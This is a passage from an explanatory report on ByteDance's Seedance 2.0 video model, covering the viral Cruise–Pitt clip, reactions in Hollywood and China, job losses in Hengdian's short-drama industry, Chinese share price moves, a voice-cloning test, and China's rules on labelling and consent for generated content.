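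Ray Seilie, a lawyer quoted in TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood's Latest AI Boogeyman*, suggested that the release might have been China showing its technical strength, as with DeepSeek. The article gives no evidence of a government role. Seilie also said that letting users type whatever they liked was very effective advertising, which is easier to support.

### Tom Cruise against Brad Pitt

The clip that alarmed Hollywood came from Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director. He posted it on X on 10 or 11 February, depending on the time zone. In the 15-second clip, likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, neither of whom took part, fight on a crumbling rooftop and shout at each other about the death of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The clip has sweeping camera moves and music.

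Robinson wrote that the clip was "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2." He added that if the people who say Hollywood is "cooked" (finished) are right, they may be cooked too.

TheWrap gives 1.7 million views, while Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) gives more than 5 million by 16 February. The lower number may be for a single post and the higher one for all copies.

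According to The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*, the clip began to spread widely when Rhett Reese, a co-writer of the *Deadpool* films, reposted it with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film that viewers couldn't tell from a Hollywood release. He told The New York Times that he could see the technology "costing jobs all over the place," and that an AI screenplay would be cheaper than one of his.

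A 15-second fight is weak evidence for a prediction about whole films. The makers of *Hell Grind*, who used the same model, had to discard most of the clips they generated. But Reese was talking about where the technology was heading, and ByteDance doubled the maximum clip length within six months.

In The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), Robinson said he made the clip "as a dumb joke" and reacted to the result with "Oh shit." The article says he used a two-line prompt and waited minutes for the video. Robinson said many people in the industry had had their heads in the sand, and asked why a Marvel production should spend seven months simulating water when a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes.

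### Did stunt performers supply the fight?

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, doubted the story. In a blog post that Kotaku (2026) reported on, he described finding green-screen footage of two stuntmen on Seedance's website, performing the same choreography. He published a comparison video and asked whether the input had been only two lines of text, or had also included the stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces. Seedance 2.0 accepts filmed movement as a reference, so his explanation is technically possible.

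The apparent match is Peterson's best evidence. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* considered the side-by-side video persuasive but could not find the original footage on the site, where several links were dead.

Peterson's other clues are weaker. He noted that none of the punches land, as when actors avoid hurting each other, but a model trained on film fights would probably generate the same thing, because most punches in films miss. He also thought that someone had made a separate clip for each camera angle and joined them, which isn't necessary with a multi-shot model.

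Robinson later posted variations with different dialogue, character details and camera angles but the same setting and core choreography, according to The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning*. A text prompt alone would be unlikely to produce the same fight repeatedly, because each clip starts from new random noise. This suggests that a video guided at least the later versions, though it could have been Robinson's own first clip.

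CGTN (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, reported on 10 February that ByteDance had disabled the use of real people's images and videos as references, which counts against Peterson's explanation. If the block already applied to the version Robinson used, it should have stopped both the stunt footage and the actors' photographs. But Robinson may have made the clip before the block or had access without it.

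Robinson's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because a user can upload files along with a "2 line prompt". A stunt reference is plausible, but only the full list of inputs could confirm it or rule it out.

David Slack, a television writer, called the clip "a con," which went further than the evidence. Even if the model had been given a stunt video, it would have had to generate everything except the fight, though the clip would then be much weaker evidence of whether one person can do without a stunt team.

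### Chinese directors try it out

Feng Ji, producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, expected an unprecedented surge in how much video the industry could make, and a change in how it works. Pan Tianhong, whose test using his own face and voice led to restrictions, also praised the model, saying that the camera in its fight scenes changed angle much as a human director would move it.

Jia Zhangke, one of China's most respected film directors, made a short film with Seedance 2.0 for the Lunar New Year. In *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, he and an AI version of himself discuss creativity as they revisit scenes from his films. Near the end, the AI Jia suggests going to see "the new era," and the other Jia replies, "This is my work." Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film* takes the reply to mean that authorship still belongs to the human. However,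 both Jias on screen are AI-generated, according to TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026), so an AI likeness of the director speaks that line too.

Jia wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing film, because film had always existed alongside new technology. He added that the camera was once "an unsettling invention" and that what mattered was how people used technology.

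According to TechNode (2026), the team of Yuen Woo-ping, a director known for martial arts films, discovered during post-production that the model could make sequences with several shots, and used it to help create the end credits of his cinema release *Blades of the Guardians*. This was a modest use, since audiences forgive odd movements more easily in the credits than in the main fight.

These endorsements are not independent reviews. Yuen made his comments to Doubao, a ByteDance brand, which also worked with Jia on the short film. Both men had experience with the model, but ByteDance had good reason to publicise the directors who liked it.

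The model later received some recognition at film events. In May, *Hell Grind* premiered at an AI film summit held alongside the Cannes festival. Chang also reports in *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes* that two Seedance shorts from the Chinese platform Chushou AI were among 21 works selected from more than 1,000 submissions.

### Spectacle without much story

Simu Liu, the star of Marvel's martial arts film *Shang-Chi*, dismissed the Cruise and Pitt fight with an obscenity and said that anyone who had seen a martial arts film could tell it was terrible, according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*. Reese, a writer, thought the same 15-second clip looked like a finished Hollywood scene. They may have disagreed so sharply because Liu knows the craft well enough to notice faults in the choreography that Reese missed.

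Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on *Rick and Morty*, saw her social media fill with anime, science fiction and superhero battles that week. "I haven't seen anything good yet," she told The New York Times, adding that she had found none of it poignant or even provocative. She said such services were "averaging machines" at best.

The writer and director Zack Morrison called a Spider-Man clip "a screensaver" because it had no story or "dramatic spine." The character swings between buildings but wants nothing and has nothing to lose. TechRadar's reviewer preferred Jia's film because it had a story, despite its stilted dialogue and the unreal sheen on some of the images. Another TechRadar article, *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to*, lists the videos' odd movements, lack of blinking and heavy reliance on hand-to-hand combat.

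*Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope* acknowledges that the model produces livelier action and better sound than its competitors, but still calls its output "slop," a common insult for mass-produced AI content. The article finds this easy to see in the viral clips of stars and copyrighted characters but much harder to see in Jia's film.

The format explains some of this. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a fight or a joke, and using a famous face means the user doesn't have to introduce a character. A clip of two strangers slowly falling out would be harder to make and would attract far fewer views. A longer limit would not by itself give users ideas for what to say. The critics were therefore judging what people chose to share as much as what the model could do.

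Viewers of short dramas may care less. On Douyin alone, 220,000 new AI-generated dramas drew 500 billion views in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm DataEye cited in McCarthy and Jiang's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*. That averages about 2.3 million views per drama, or only about 38,000 per episode if a typical drama has 60 episodes and each view is one play of one episode. The total reflects a huge supply and a large audience, but it doesn't show that many of the stories were popular.

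### Actors and crews

The clearest effects on work appeared in Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province full of film sets. A year earlier, so many crews were shooting short dramas there that actors could hear lines from neighbouring sets, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting parts, earned 800 to 1,500 yuan ($118 to $221) a day.

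Zhuang Wenjie, another actor, returned to Hengdian after the February holiday and found the streets empty. It took her a few weeks to connect this with the AI dramas in her social media feeds, and she left in April. Actors who stayed told McCarthy and Jiang about offers of 300 yuan a day for leading roles that used to pay thousands. Liu Yuzhan, who used to book four roles a month, now also delivers food. OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Actor Unemployment in China* (2026) describes an actor, Zhang Xiaolei, who ran out of work and went back to farming.

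People working behind the camera were affected too. Fan Xiang, a photographer, had one job in March and earned less than 5,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*. The actress Hao Lei said AI could eventually replace 90% of actors.

Estimates of how many people are at risk differ widely. The Standard says that more than two million depend on short dramas for a living, while PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* (2026) cites The Economist's estimate that the industry created 700,000 jobs. The larger number may include occasional workers.

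Seedance 2.0 was probably not the only cause. According to an AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article, ByteDance's drama app, Hongguo, withdrew guaranteed payments from many live-action producers in late February. If so, some productions lost their funding just as the cheaper method arrived. The two causes are hard to separate because cheap AI dramas also gave Hongguo less reason to pay for filmed ones.

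Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes former animators, cinematographers and visual-effects artists who now help build systems that script, storyboard, generate and revise dramas. One of them, Chen Hao, spent nearly a decade learning each new release of Nuke, a standard visual-effects program. The studio still values their eye for a shot, but it can't offer jobs to many of their old colleagues because it aims to let one person do the work of a crew.

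AI production work is also insecure. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student in Jinan, founded a company that turned to AI production in April. Clients first paid about 1,000 yuan per minute of finished video, but some now offer 150 yuan. His staff include "card-pullers," whose whole job is to generate clips over and over.

Yu Shutian, an actor whose fans spotted an AI character that looked like her, has started using the technology as she moves into directing. Junlin, a 24-year-old who plays assassins, stayed in Hengdian but worked only seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. She believes AI can't replace a real person but said it might be able to replace her.

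### Why China's industry was warmer

The contrast between the two countries depends partly on who was speaking. The Chinese people quoted in the press in February were mainly producers and established directors, who decide what to make and can gain from cheaper production. In the United States, writers and the actors' union were prominent from the start, although the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, condemned the model a day before the union did. By summer, actors in Hengdian were saying much the same things as Reese.

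Money explains much of the producers' enthusiasm. An AI short drama costs far less than a filmed one and takes less than five days to make, compared with the usual 15 to 30, according to Caixin's *China's Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). Companies that already made dramas quickly and cheaply could switch within weeks. Hollywood studios have much more to protect, including valuable characters and contracts with stars, and the viral clips used the characters and the stars' likenesses without permission.

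Hollywood's workers also had unions. Writers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. SAG-AFTRA, which represents more than 160,000 performers and media workers, condemned Seedance 2.0 within days. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, pointed out that studios bound by the union's contracts could not make such a clip without the actors' specific consent. Hengdian's actors mostly work from job to job and have no comparable union.

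The studios had their own reasons to object publicly. TheWrap notes that they faced labour negotiations that year, and that attacking Seedance let them present themselves as defenders of creative workers. Most had pressed OpenAI quietly when Sora 2 caused a similar scare, and Disney later agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. ByteDance had no such partnerships in Hollywood, and TikTok competes with films and television for people's time. The studios sent legal letters within days.

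In China, ByteDance is the industry's supplier, distributor and source of income. A producer who makes dramas with Seedance and releases them on Hongguo has little to gain from publicly criticising the company. Judging by the Beijing Daily hashtag, national pride may also have contributed to the warm reception, although the video that drew a million views on Weibo starred two American celebrities.

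## How Chinese share prices moved

Investors shared the enthusiasm of China's producers, but ByteDance is not publicly traded, so they looked for listed companies that might profit from cheap video. Companies that own stories, such as COL Group and iReader, were obvious candidates. Both publish online fiction and have moved into short dramas. If an adaptation costs a tenth as much, a publisher can afford to adapt novels that would never have earned back the cost of filming.

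Brokers encouraged this reasoning. On 9 February, 苏 and 周 (2026) predicted in *Seedance2.0 或将加速漫剧行业发展* that the model could speed up the growth of AI comic dramas, which are short animated series in a comic-book style. A broker's note summarised in Wallstreetcn's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* (2026) also listed online shopping as a likely winner and put the share of usable clips above 90%. That figure looks optimistic compared with ByteDance's own later tests, in which a smaller share of clips was usable on all three picture measures.

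Advertising agencies could hope to make commercials for less, and suppliers of chips and data-centre equipment could hope for more orders, since generating video takes a lot of computing. But a tool that everyone can buy doesn't necessarily raise its users' profits, because competitors get the same savings and can cut their prices. International Business Times' *Seedance 2.0* reported a belief in the market that owners of intellectual property would gain most. This makes sense, since popular novels remain scarce even when video is cheap to make. Studios without their own stories or audience had less to gain, and by summer many of them were working for much lower fees.

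### Daily price limits

Mainland Chinese exchanges limit how far most shares can rise or fall in a day from the previous close. The limit is 10% on the main boards of Shanghai and Shenzhen. It is 20% on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies, and on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. Hong Kong has no equivalent daily limit.

COL Group trades on ChiNext, where shares can rise by up to 20% in a day, and iReader trades on Shanghai's main board, where the limit is 10%. When both hit their limits, COL Group's larger gain isn't evidence of stronger demand.

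Trading can continue at the limit price, but if few holders want to sell, the remaining buyers have to try again the next day. Part of a second day's rise may therefore come from demand left over from the first. Several days in a row at the limit can also attract traders who care little about the business and expect another rise.

### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday 9 February, the first trading day after users got access, COL Group rose 20%, and Shanghai Film and the games company Perfect World each rose 10%, according to *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0, sparking major rally in AI stocks* (Shah, 2026). iReader also reached its daily limit. On Tuesday, COL Group rose 20% again, and the film company Beijing Enlight Media also closed 20% higher, according to *China Stocks Gain as Media Shares Rally* (Samonte, 2026).

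The table compares COL Group's shares with the ChiNext index and the other three shares with the Shanghai Composite, the broad index of Shanghai-listed shares.

| Share | Daily limit | 9 February | Lead over index | 10 February | Lead over index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COL Group | 20% | +20% | 17.0 points | +20% | 20.4 points |
| iReader | 10% | +10% | 8.6 points | +10% | 9.9 points |
| Shanghai Film | 10% | +10% | 8.6 points | +10% | 9.9 points |
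| Cambricon (AI chips) | 20% | +4.8% | 3.4 points | +1.3% | 1.2 points |

COL Group's shares rose by the 20% daily limit on two days, a combined gain of 44% because the second rise applied to the already higher price. The advertising company BlueFocus gained 5% on Monday, only about two percentage points more than the ChiNext index.

Monday's share prices are a poor measure of Seedance's effect, because almost everything rose. RTHK's *HSI soars past 27,000 amid Asian bullishness* (2026) called it the mainland's best day in a month. The Dow Jones index had closed above 50,000 for the first time on Friday, Japanese shares had reached records after an election, and Chinese brokers were advising clients to hold their shares through the holiday. Trading Economics' *China Stocks Rise as Tech, Miners Rebound* (2026) lists a 17.8% gain for Suzhou TFC Optical, which makes optical components and could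 conceivably benefit from Seedance as a supplier of computing hardware. It also lists a 10% gain for Hunan Silver, a miner with no way to benefit from the model.

These are the closing levels for four of that week's five trading days:

| Index | 9 February | 10 February | 12 February | 13 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | 4,123 (+1.41%) | 4,128 (+0.13%) | 4,134 (+0.05%) | 4,082 (−1.26%) |
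| ChiNext | 3,332 (+2.98%) | 3,320 (−0.37%) | 3,328 (+1.32%) | 3,275 (−1.57%) |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 27,027 (+1.76%) | 27,183 (+0.58%) | 27,032 (−0.86%) | 26,567 (−1.72%) |

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, closed 1.6% higher on Monday. Some early articles, which reported a 1.4% rise, linked it to Seedance, but Tuesday's figures make that link doubtful. RTHK's *HK stocks up as mainland trades thin ahead of holiday* (2026) reports that an index of media shares rose 4.2% on Tuesday and one of film and television shares rose 9.3%, yet the Shanghai Composite barely moved. Since media shares rose that much without lifting the market, they probably weren't the main reason it rose on Monday.

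### Cinema tickets or Seedance?

Tuesday is the better day for judging Seedance's effect on share prices because the market was calm, but film companies also had good news about ticket sales. Advance sales for the Spring Festival, the most important season for Chinese cinemas, opened on Monday and passed 100 million yuan by Tuesday afternoon, according to Finet (2026). Finet attributes the rally to both ticket sales and Seedance.

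The list of winners supports this, since it includes Wanda Film, Hengdian Film and Jinyi, which all run cinemas and rose by their daily limits. Cinemas gain when people go out to see films, and a surge of cheap video for phones might keep them at home. RTHK had attributed Monday's rise in film and media shares to expected holiday spending and did not mention Seedance.

COL Group and iReader are a cleaner test of Seedance's effect because neither depends on cinema tickets. Their shares rose by the daily limit on both days, and the timing fits the spread of the clips. Seedance does not explain the whole rise, since investors were already interested in AI dramas, but it is the best explanation for why these two publishers rose so much faster than their indexes.

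On Wednesday, Premier Li Qiang called for better coordination of electricity and computing for AI. On Thursday, shares in the AI company Zhipu rose nearly 30% after it released a new model, according to RTHK's *Tech hit for HK as mainland AI call sees smart moves* (2026), and mainland AI shares gained about 2%. ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 that day, but the other AI news makes these gains weak evidence of the model's effect on share prices.

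### Kuaishou

Shares in Kuaishou, which owns the competing model Kling, fell 2.7% to HK$69.30 on Monday, while the Hang Seng rose 1.76%. They were the closest thing to a direct test of how investors saw the competition. If investors had expected Seedance to help the whole sector, Kuaishou's shares should have risen, as COL Group's did.

Dow Jones Newswires' *Kuaishou Technology Stock Falls 2.7% in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that 81.4 million shares were traded, well over twice the recent average. The stock had now fallen seven days in a row, so the decline had begun more than a week before anyone outside ByteDance could try Seedance 2.0. The release of Kling 3.0 on 5 February hadn't stopped it. The heavy trading still suggests that investors were reacting to something new.

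On Tuesday, Kuaishou opened more than 4% higher and reached HK$72.70, above its close of about HK$71.20 on the Friday before the Seedance release. Stock News' *Kuaishou-W Rises Over 4% at Open Following CCTV Spring Festival Gala Partnership* (2026) links the rebound to the company's agreement to show the Spring Festival Gala and to Kling 3.0.

Kuaishou's rebound didn't last. On 12 February, Goldman Sachs set a target of HK$87 for the shares, about 25% above their price at the time, according to Stock News' *Goldman Sachs Reaffirms Buy Rating on Kuaishou, Citing Undervalued Kling AI*. That implies a price of roughly HK$69.60, almost the same as Monday's close. The Hang Seng was also back at Monday's level, so Kuaishou had not recovered Monday's loss relative to the index.

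Goldman's analysts thought investors were too worried. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs* reports that they did not see AI video as a winner-takes-all market and expected it to grow fast enough for both Kling and Seedance to benefit. Investors seem to have been less sure, at least that week. They bought companies that could use cheap video and sold Kuaishou, which made the competing generator Kling. Kuaishou's shares fell only modestly, but the company earned most of its money from advertising and livestreaming, so even serious worries about Kling would have had a limited effect on the share price.

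### Warnings from the companies

AI drama shares, which had been rallying, moved in different directions on Thursday 12 February, the day of the official launch. iReader rose by the daily limit for a fourth day, bringing its gain to about 46%. Bona Film and H&R Century, a drama company that had risen by the limit on Tuesday, fell sharply. Investors had already seen five days of clips, so they may have learned little from the launch itself.

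That evening, iReader warned shareholders about the risks of trading its shares. AI short dramas would account for no more than 1% of its main business revenue for 2025, according to the Securities Times' *AI漫剧概念受市场追捧* (2026), and the company expected a net loss of 195 million yuan for the year. For AI dramas alone to justify the rise, they would have to be worth 46% of the company's earlier market value.

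The case for buying iReader shares was stronger than that comparison suggests. Short dramas and related products had become the company's largest line of business, and Seedance could make many of them cheaper to produce. Investors were also paying for future profits, which would not appear in the 2025 accounts.

The construction company Decai also rose by the daily limit four days running, although it had much less to offer investors. It rose because it indirectly owned 51% of a small firm that the press had linked to comic dramas. The firm was founded on 5 December 2025, had paid-in capital of 3 million yuan and had no orders or revenue from comic dramas. Buyers who had studied those figures could hardly have thought that Seedance made Decai 46% more valuable, and were more likely betting that someone else would pay more the next day.

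### After the holiday

On Friday 13 February, the last session before the Lunar New Year closure, the ChiNext index fell 1.57%. RTHK's *Hang Seng Index retreats as holiday mood thins trades* (2026) describes thin trading on the mainland, though chipmakers gained on hopes of further Chinese advances in AI. Investors favoured technology over the week as a whole. The STAR 50, an index of large technology companies, rose 3.37%, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's weekly figures, while the Shanghai Composite rose only 0.41%.

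Mainland trading resumed on Tuesday 24 February, and the CSI 300 rose 1%. Bloomberg's *Chinese Stocks Gain After Holiday on Tariff Relief, AI Buzz* (2026) attributes the gain to a US Supreme Court decision against President Trump's tariffs and to optimism about Chinese technology. Hardware makers were among the day's best performers.

Investors' preference for technology shares then faded. Between 13 and 27 February, the STAR 50 rose 1.2% and the Shanghai Composite 2.0%, judging by the closing levels in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Newsletter* (2026). The CSI 300 ended February only 0.09% above its January close. Seedance produced no lasting rise in the wider market, whatever its effect on a few publishers' shares. By 3 April, the Shanghai Composite had dropped to about 3,880 as investors worried about a war in the Middle East, so it is hard to trace Seedance's effect on any share up to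 that date.

Three executives of COL Group (Chinese name Zhongwen Online) sold shares after the launch, but they had disclosed the plan on 3 February, four days before the first users could try Seedance 2.0. They then had to wait 15 trading days, so they couldn't sell until early March. They sold 649,682 shares, or 0.09% of the company, according to Zhongwen Online's *Announcement on the Completion of Share Reduction Plan* (2026). The sales were too small and planned too early to be evidence of what management thought of the rally.

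Investors bought COL Group shares in February because they expected the company to benefit from the model. COL gained a business link to the model in August, when it agreed to work with Volcano Engine on combining AI with its stories, according to 证券时报's *中文在线：与火山引擎达成深度业务合作，共探AI与IP内容融合*.

AI drama shares surged again in October, eight months after the launch. H&R Century, which had fallen sharply on 12 February, and the television producer Ciwen Media both rose by their daily limit for several days in a row, with Ciwen reaching 10.89 yuan. Yicai's *Chinese AI Short Drama Stocks Rise Amid Intensifying Performance Divergence* (2026) reports that some companies in the group were making solid profits from AI dramas while others still had no revenue from them.

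Kuaishou's shares kept falling. They closed at HK$52.60 on 12 May, even after rising 1.9% on news that Kling would seek outside investors (Liao, *Kuaishou’s Stock Rises on Reports of Potential Kling AI Spinoff*). On 30 October, etnet (2026) quoted them at HK$26.98, 61% below their close on 9 February. Seedance may have contributed by taking customers from Kling, but Kuaishou's older businesses had also weakened and its spending had risen.

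### The $900 billion claim

The dates don't support the claim on some promotional websites that Seedance 2.0 caused American technology shares to lose about $900 billion in value. That would be about 50% more than Nvidia lost on the worst day of the DeepSeek scare in 2025.

Technology shares around the world fell sharply in the week of 2 to 6 February, according to RTHK, on fears that AI would disrupt existing businesses. The sell-off left the Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, down nearly 2%. It came before Seedance 2.0 reached its first users on Saturday 7 February.

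American technology shares also fell on Thursday 12 February, the day of the official launch, and this fall best fits the $900 billion claim. RTHK's report on it mentions caution before US inflation figures but not Seedance. By then, investors had already had three full trading days to react to the clips. The timing is weak evidence that the launch caused the fall, and far too weak to support a claim this large.

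## Copied voices and faces, and China's rules on generated content

On Monday 9 February, the technology reviewer Pan Tianhong, founder of the video channel MediaStorm, published a Seedance 2.0 result that he called "terrifying". He had given the model a photograph of his face and no voice recording, and it generated a clip in which he spoke in a voice very close to his own. CGTN quotes him as saying that he hadn't written a prompt either, yet "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face."

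According to Sixth Tone, the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, all from a single photo. The back view is the least surprising of these results, because a front view of someone's haircut and jacket is usually enough to generate a plausible back view. The office is harder to explain, because a portrait shows little about where someone works unless the workplace is in the background.

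The operators of ByteDance's Jimeng site responded the same day by announcing that it would no longer accept "real-human-like photos or videos" as reference subjects, in a statement that TechNode quotes from Sina Tech. Villpress also quotes ByteDance as saying "the boundary of creativity is respect," and reports that the test had attracted more attention than the company expected.

### Learned from his videos or guessed from his face?

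One explanation is that the training data included Pan's own videos. Since the model estimates the sound partly from the picture, a face can influence the voice. For an unfamiliar face, many voices are plausible, and the random noise largely determines which one the model generates. But if the same face appears with the same voice in hundreds of training clips, that voice becomes by far the best estimate. A network could learn this pairing from a reviewer who talks to the camera for hours, often in the same rooms.

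The other explanation is that the model predicts a voice from any face. A face shows a person's sex and approximate age, which are related to pitch and tone. A model that has learned these patterns could give any man of Pan's age a voice typical of that group, and Pan's real voice may be close to it. Listeners may also hear more resemblance than there is when a familiar face moves its lips in time with the words.

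The model seems more likely to have learned from his videos. A guess based on someone's age and sex can't supply their accent, pace and habits of speech, or their office. But this is one man's test, and many video companies' offices look alike. Neither CGTN nor Sixth Tone reports how many clips Pan generated, and a reviewer would naturally show the most striking one.

A third possibility is that the language model that rewrites prompts recognised Pan in the photo and added his name to the caption before the video network started work. But the video network would still have needed to learn to associate that name with his voice.

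### An experiment to tell them apart

A researcher could recruit 40 people with many hours of public video and 40 with none, then give the model one photo of each person against a plain background. Every prompt would ask for the same spoken sentence without describing the voice. Listeners would hear the generated voice and choose the closest match from five real recordings, one from the person in the photo and four from people of the same sex, age and regional accent. If the generated voice were only typical of that group, listeners would choose the right person about 20% of the time.

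| Group | If the model learned from footage | If the model guesses from faces |
|---|---|---|
| People with many hours of public video | Well above 20% | The same rate in both groups, at or above 20% |
| People with no public video | About 20% | The same rate in both groups, at or above 20% |

If listeners matched 60% of the much-filmed people and 20% of the others, the standard error of the difference would be

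$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{40}} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. A gap of 40 points would be four times that, far too large to put down to chance. If both groups scored above 20% but the much-filmed people scored higher, the model would be doing some of each.

Dubbed actors would provide an even stronger test. In many Chinese costume dramas, voice actors dub the on-screen actors' lines. If a photo of an on-screen actor produced the voice actor's voice, the model must have learned it from footage, since a face cannot reveal someone else's voice.

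ByteDance has not published such a test, and its restrictions make one difficult for outsiders to run. Jimeng now rejects photos of real people unless the people pictured verify their identity, which involves recording their voice. That recording could give the model the information the test needs to withhold.

### Did ByteDance train on users' videos?

ByteDance has not said whether its training videos include uploads to Douyin. Its developers said the videos for version 1.0 came from "public and licensed" collections, a description that could cover any video people can watch online.

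Even if the model learned Pan's voice from footage of him, his test can't show where ByteDance got that footage or whether he had agreed to its use. He also publishes on Bilibili, a video site that ByteDance doesn't own, and popular videos spread to other sites as copies and excerpts.

The source of the training data matters under Chinese law because the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) require developers to follow personal information protection rules when their training data contains such information. Agreeing to a platform's terms is also different from consenting to have one's voice copied, so proof that a video came from Douyin wouldn't by itself show that its use was lawful.

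### Identity checks

ByteDance replaced open access to the feature with a live check that required users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar in Jimeng or Doubao. A live recording is harder to fake than a photo, which anyone can copy from social media. Sixth Tone reports that Jimeng also blocked direct uploads of celebrities' faces.

A live check works only for people who want to appear in their own videos, so a studio that has hired an actor needs another route. In a note to the official launch post on 12 February, ByteDance Seed said that using a real person's portrait as a reference requires either identity verification or "prior legal authorization". A headline from 16 February in OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026) still describes references to real faces as unsupported for the time being,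 so ByteDance Seed may have stated the rule before the service was ready for most users. Later, companies that committed to 10 million yuan a year could use licensed likenesses.

Jimeng's phrase "real-human-like" covers more than photographs of real people. A filter can detect realistic faces but can't easily distinguish real people from invented ones, so it may also reject fictional characters who look real. This is a nuisance for drama studios, which often use such characters.

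The checks apply only to uploaded files. If the model has learned a famous person's face and voice from training videos, a written prompt might be enough to produce both. To prevent this, ByteDance would need to screen prompts and finished clips as well, or remove the person from the training data and retrain the model.

### Who has to label a generated video

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, five months before Seedance 2.0 appeared. Four government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are data inside the file. The rules divide the work of labelling a video as follows:

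| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| A service that generates video, such as Jimeng | Put a prominent notice on the opening frame and near the picture during playback, and write its name or code and a content number into the file's metadata |
| A platform that shows video, such as Douyin or Bilibili | Check the metadata and add a notice beside the video |
| The person who posts it | Declare that AI generated it and use the platform's labelling tool |
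| An app store | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents |

The platform's notice depends on the evidence that a video is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies it as generated, the platform must state this clearly. If the metadata is missing but the user has declared the video as generated, the platform warns that it may be. If both are missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being generated. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, or to give others the tools to do so.

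Article 9 lets a service supply a video without a visible label if the user requests it, provided that the service's terms explain the user's duties and the service keeps a record for at least six months. This exception covers only explicit labels, so the metadata has to stay, according to the English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

Jimeng turned this exception into a paid benefit. Free users get watermarked clips, while subscribers can get them without a watermark, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. The rules don't forbid charging for unwatermarked copies. But subscribers are also likely to publish the most, so many of the most-watched videos may start out without a visible label.

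### Consent to a face or a voice

The labelling measures build on two earlier sets of rules. One of them, the provisions on deep synthesis, has been in force since 10 January 2023 and covers software that generates or alters text, pictures, sound and video. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must review what users upload and what the software produces. A developer whose tools generate or edit faces or voices must also carry out or commission a security assessment.

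Article 14 requires providers of face or voice editing tools to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. This leaves the main task to the user, who is supposed to know whose face or voice the software will change.

This procedure doesn't suit cases like Pan's clip. If a user gets a friend's permission to animate a photo and the model adds the friend's real voice unprompted, the friend has agreed only to the use of the picture, and the user had no reason to seek consent for the voice. Article 14 also refers to "editing" biometric information, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a voice generated without a recording. The requirement for a security assessment is clearer because it explicitly includes generating voices, and such an assessment might have found the problem before Pan did.

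The other earlier rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, pictures, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to that public are exempt. ByteDance could therefore test Seedance 2.0 internally without following the measures, but had to follow them once it opened the model to Jimeng's users.

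China's Civil Code protects people's names, images and reputations. Article 1019 forbids forging someone's likeness with information technology, and Article 1023 extends portrait protections to voices where applicable. The Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive and requires separate consent for its use. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate an identifiable voice without consent can infringe the speaker's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

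On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court clarified in guidelines that people may not use AI to create or distribute recognisable copies of others, including cloned faces and voices, without their consent. Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) describes the guidelines as the court's first rules on AI disputes and notes that China still has no general AI law.

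The test is whether others can recognise the person, so a close copy of a voice can infringe someone's rights whether the model learned the voice or guessed it. It is harder to decide who should be responsible for a voice that the user didn't request, the user who published it or the company whose model produced it.

The CAC also published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" on 3 April 2026. Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes* reports that they would require explicit consent for using someone's likeness or voice and forbid using a digital person to get past face or voice recognition. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), providers would have to delete a person's data if that person withdrew consent. A provider can easily delete a stored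 avatar, but a voice learned in training has no file to delete because it is spread across the network's billions of parameters. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as still under consideration.

### Enforcement from February to September

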